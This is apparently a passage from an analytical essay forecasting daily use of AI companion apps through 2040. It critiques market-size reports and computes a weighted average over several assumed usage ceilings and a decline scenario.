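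The base case requires hours to grow about two and a half times every year until 2030. In the United States, time on companion apps grew by only 22% in the year to early 2026. Use may be growing faster elsewhere, but 700 billion hours is nearly 15 times the time people worldwide spent on *all* generative AI apps in 2025. Revenue per hour must also more than triple, largely through advertising and sales of virtual goods.

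Some market-research firms sell reports that put the AI companion market in the hundreds of billions of dollars within a decade or so. Revenue is a poor guide to adoption, because free users bring in little and a few devoted users may pay a lot. At $20 a month, $100 billion a year would require more than 400 million paying subscribers. Counting general assistants or robots as companions makes such a total easier to reach, so the definition of a companion matters more than the total. The firms also have an interest in making the market look large, as do funds that sell investments in new technology.

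### A weighted forecast

Nobody knows the ceiling, so a forecaster can weight each plausible ceiling and average the results. The table uses the three growth curves that pass through 6% in 2025 and 10% in 2027. The 10% is hypothetical, but it matches the panel's median for that year. The weights are illustrative.

| Ceiling for daily use | Weight | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 50% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
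| 30% | 35% | 17.6% | 29.4% |
| 70% | 15% | 19.8% | 61.3% |
| **Weighted average** | | **16.0%** | **27.0%** |

For 2040, the calculation is 0.50 × 15.0 + 0.35 × 29.4 + 0.15 × 61.3 = 27.0.

The earlier comparisons partly support these weights. The 15% ceiling gets the most weight because it lies between current use of dating apps (6%) and near-daily video gaming (about a fifth of adults). A ceiling of 30% would put use of companions above near-daily gaming. The highest ceiling gets a weight of 15%, near the bottom of the range of base rates for majority daily use, because companions lack the network effects that helped social media. Someone else could reasonably choose quite different weights.

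The choice matters much more for 2040 than for 2030. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the lowest ceiling to the highest raises the 2030 average by 0.6 percentage points and the 2040 average by 4.6.

The second poll matters at least as much. If it finds 8% in 2027 instead of 10%, the same weights give 11% in 2030 and 21% in 2040. A single poll of AP-NORC's size could be off by two points by chance alone, so revising the forecast heavily after one result would be a mistake.

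All three curves also assume that use never falls. It might, if people try companions out of curiosity and don't come back, or if legal risks lead companies to make general chatbots less friendly. Suppose daily use peaks at 10% in 2027, falls to 6% by 2030 and reaches 2% by 2040. Giving this case a weight of 20%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, changes the forecast as follows:

- 2030: 0.80 × 16.0 + 0.20 × 6 = 14.0%
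- 2040: 0.80 × 27.0 + 0.20 × 2 = 22.0%

These are forecasts of what people will tell pollsters. The best guess from the other surveys is that actual daily use in 2025 was 3%. If that is right and poll results remain twice as high as actual use, actual use in 2040 would average 11%.

An average can also hide how lopsided the possibilities are. The four cases give 2%, 15%, 29% and 61% for 2040, and their weighted average of 22% is not close to any of them. The highest case has a weight of only 12% once the decline is included, but it accounts for a third of the average. The median outcome is 15%, half the panel's median forecast.
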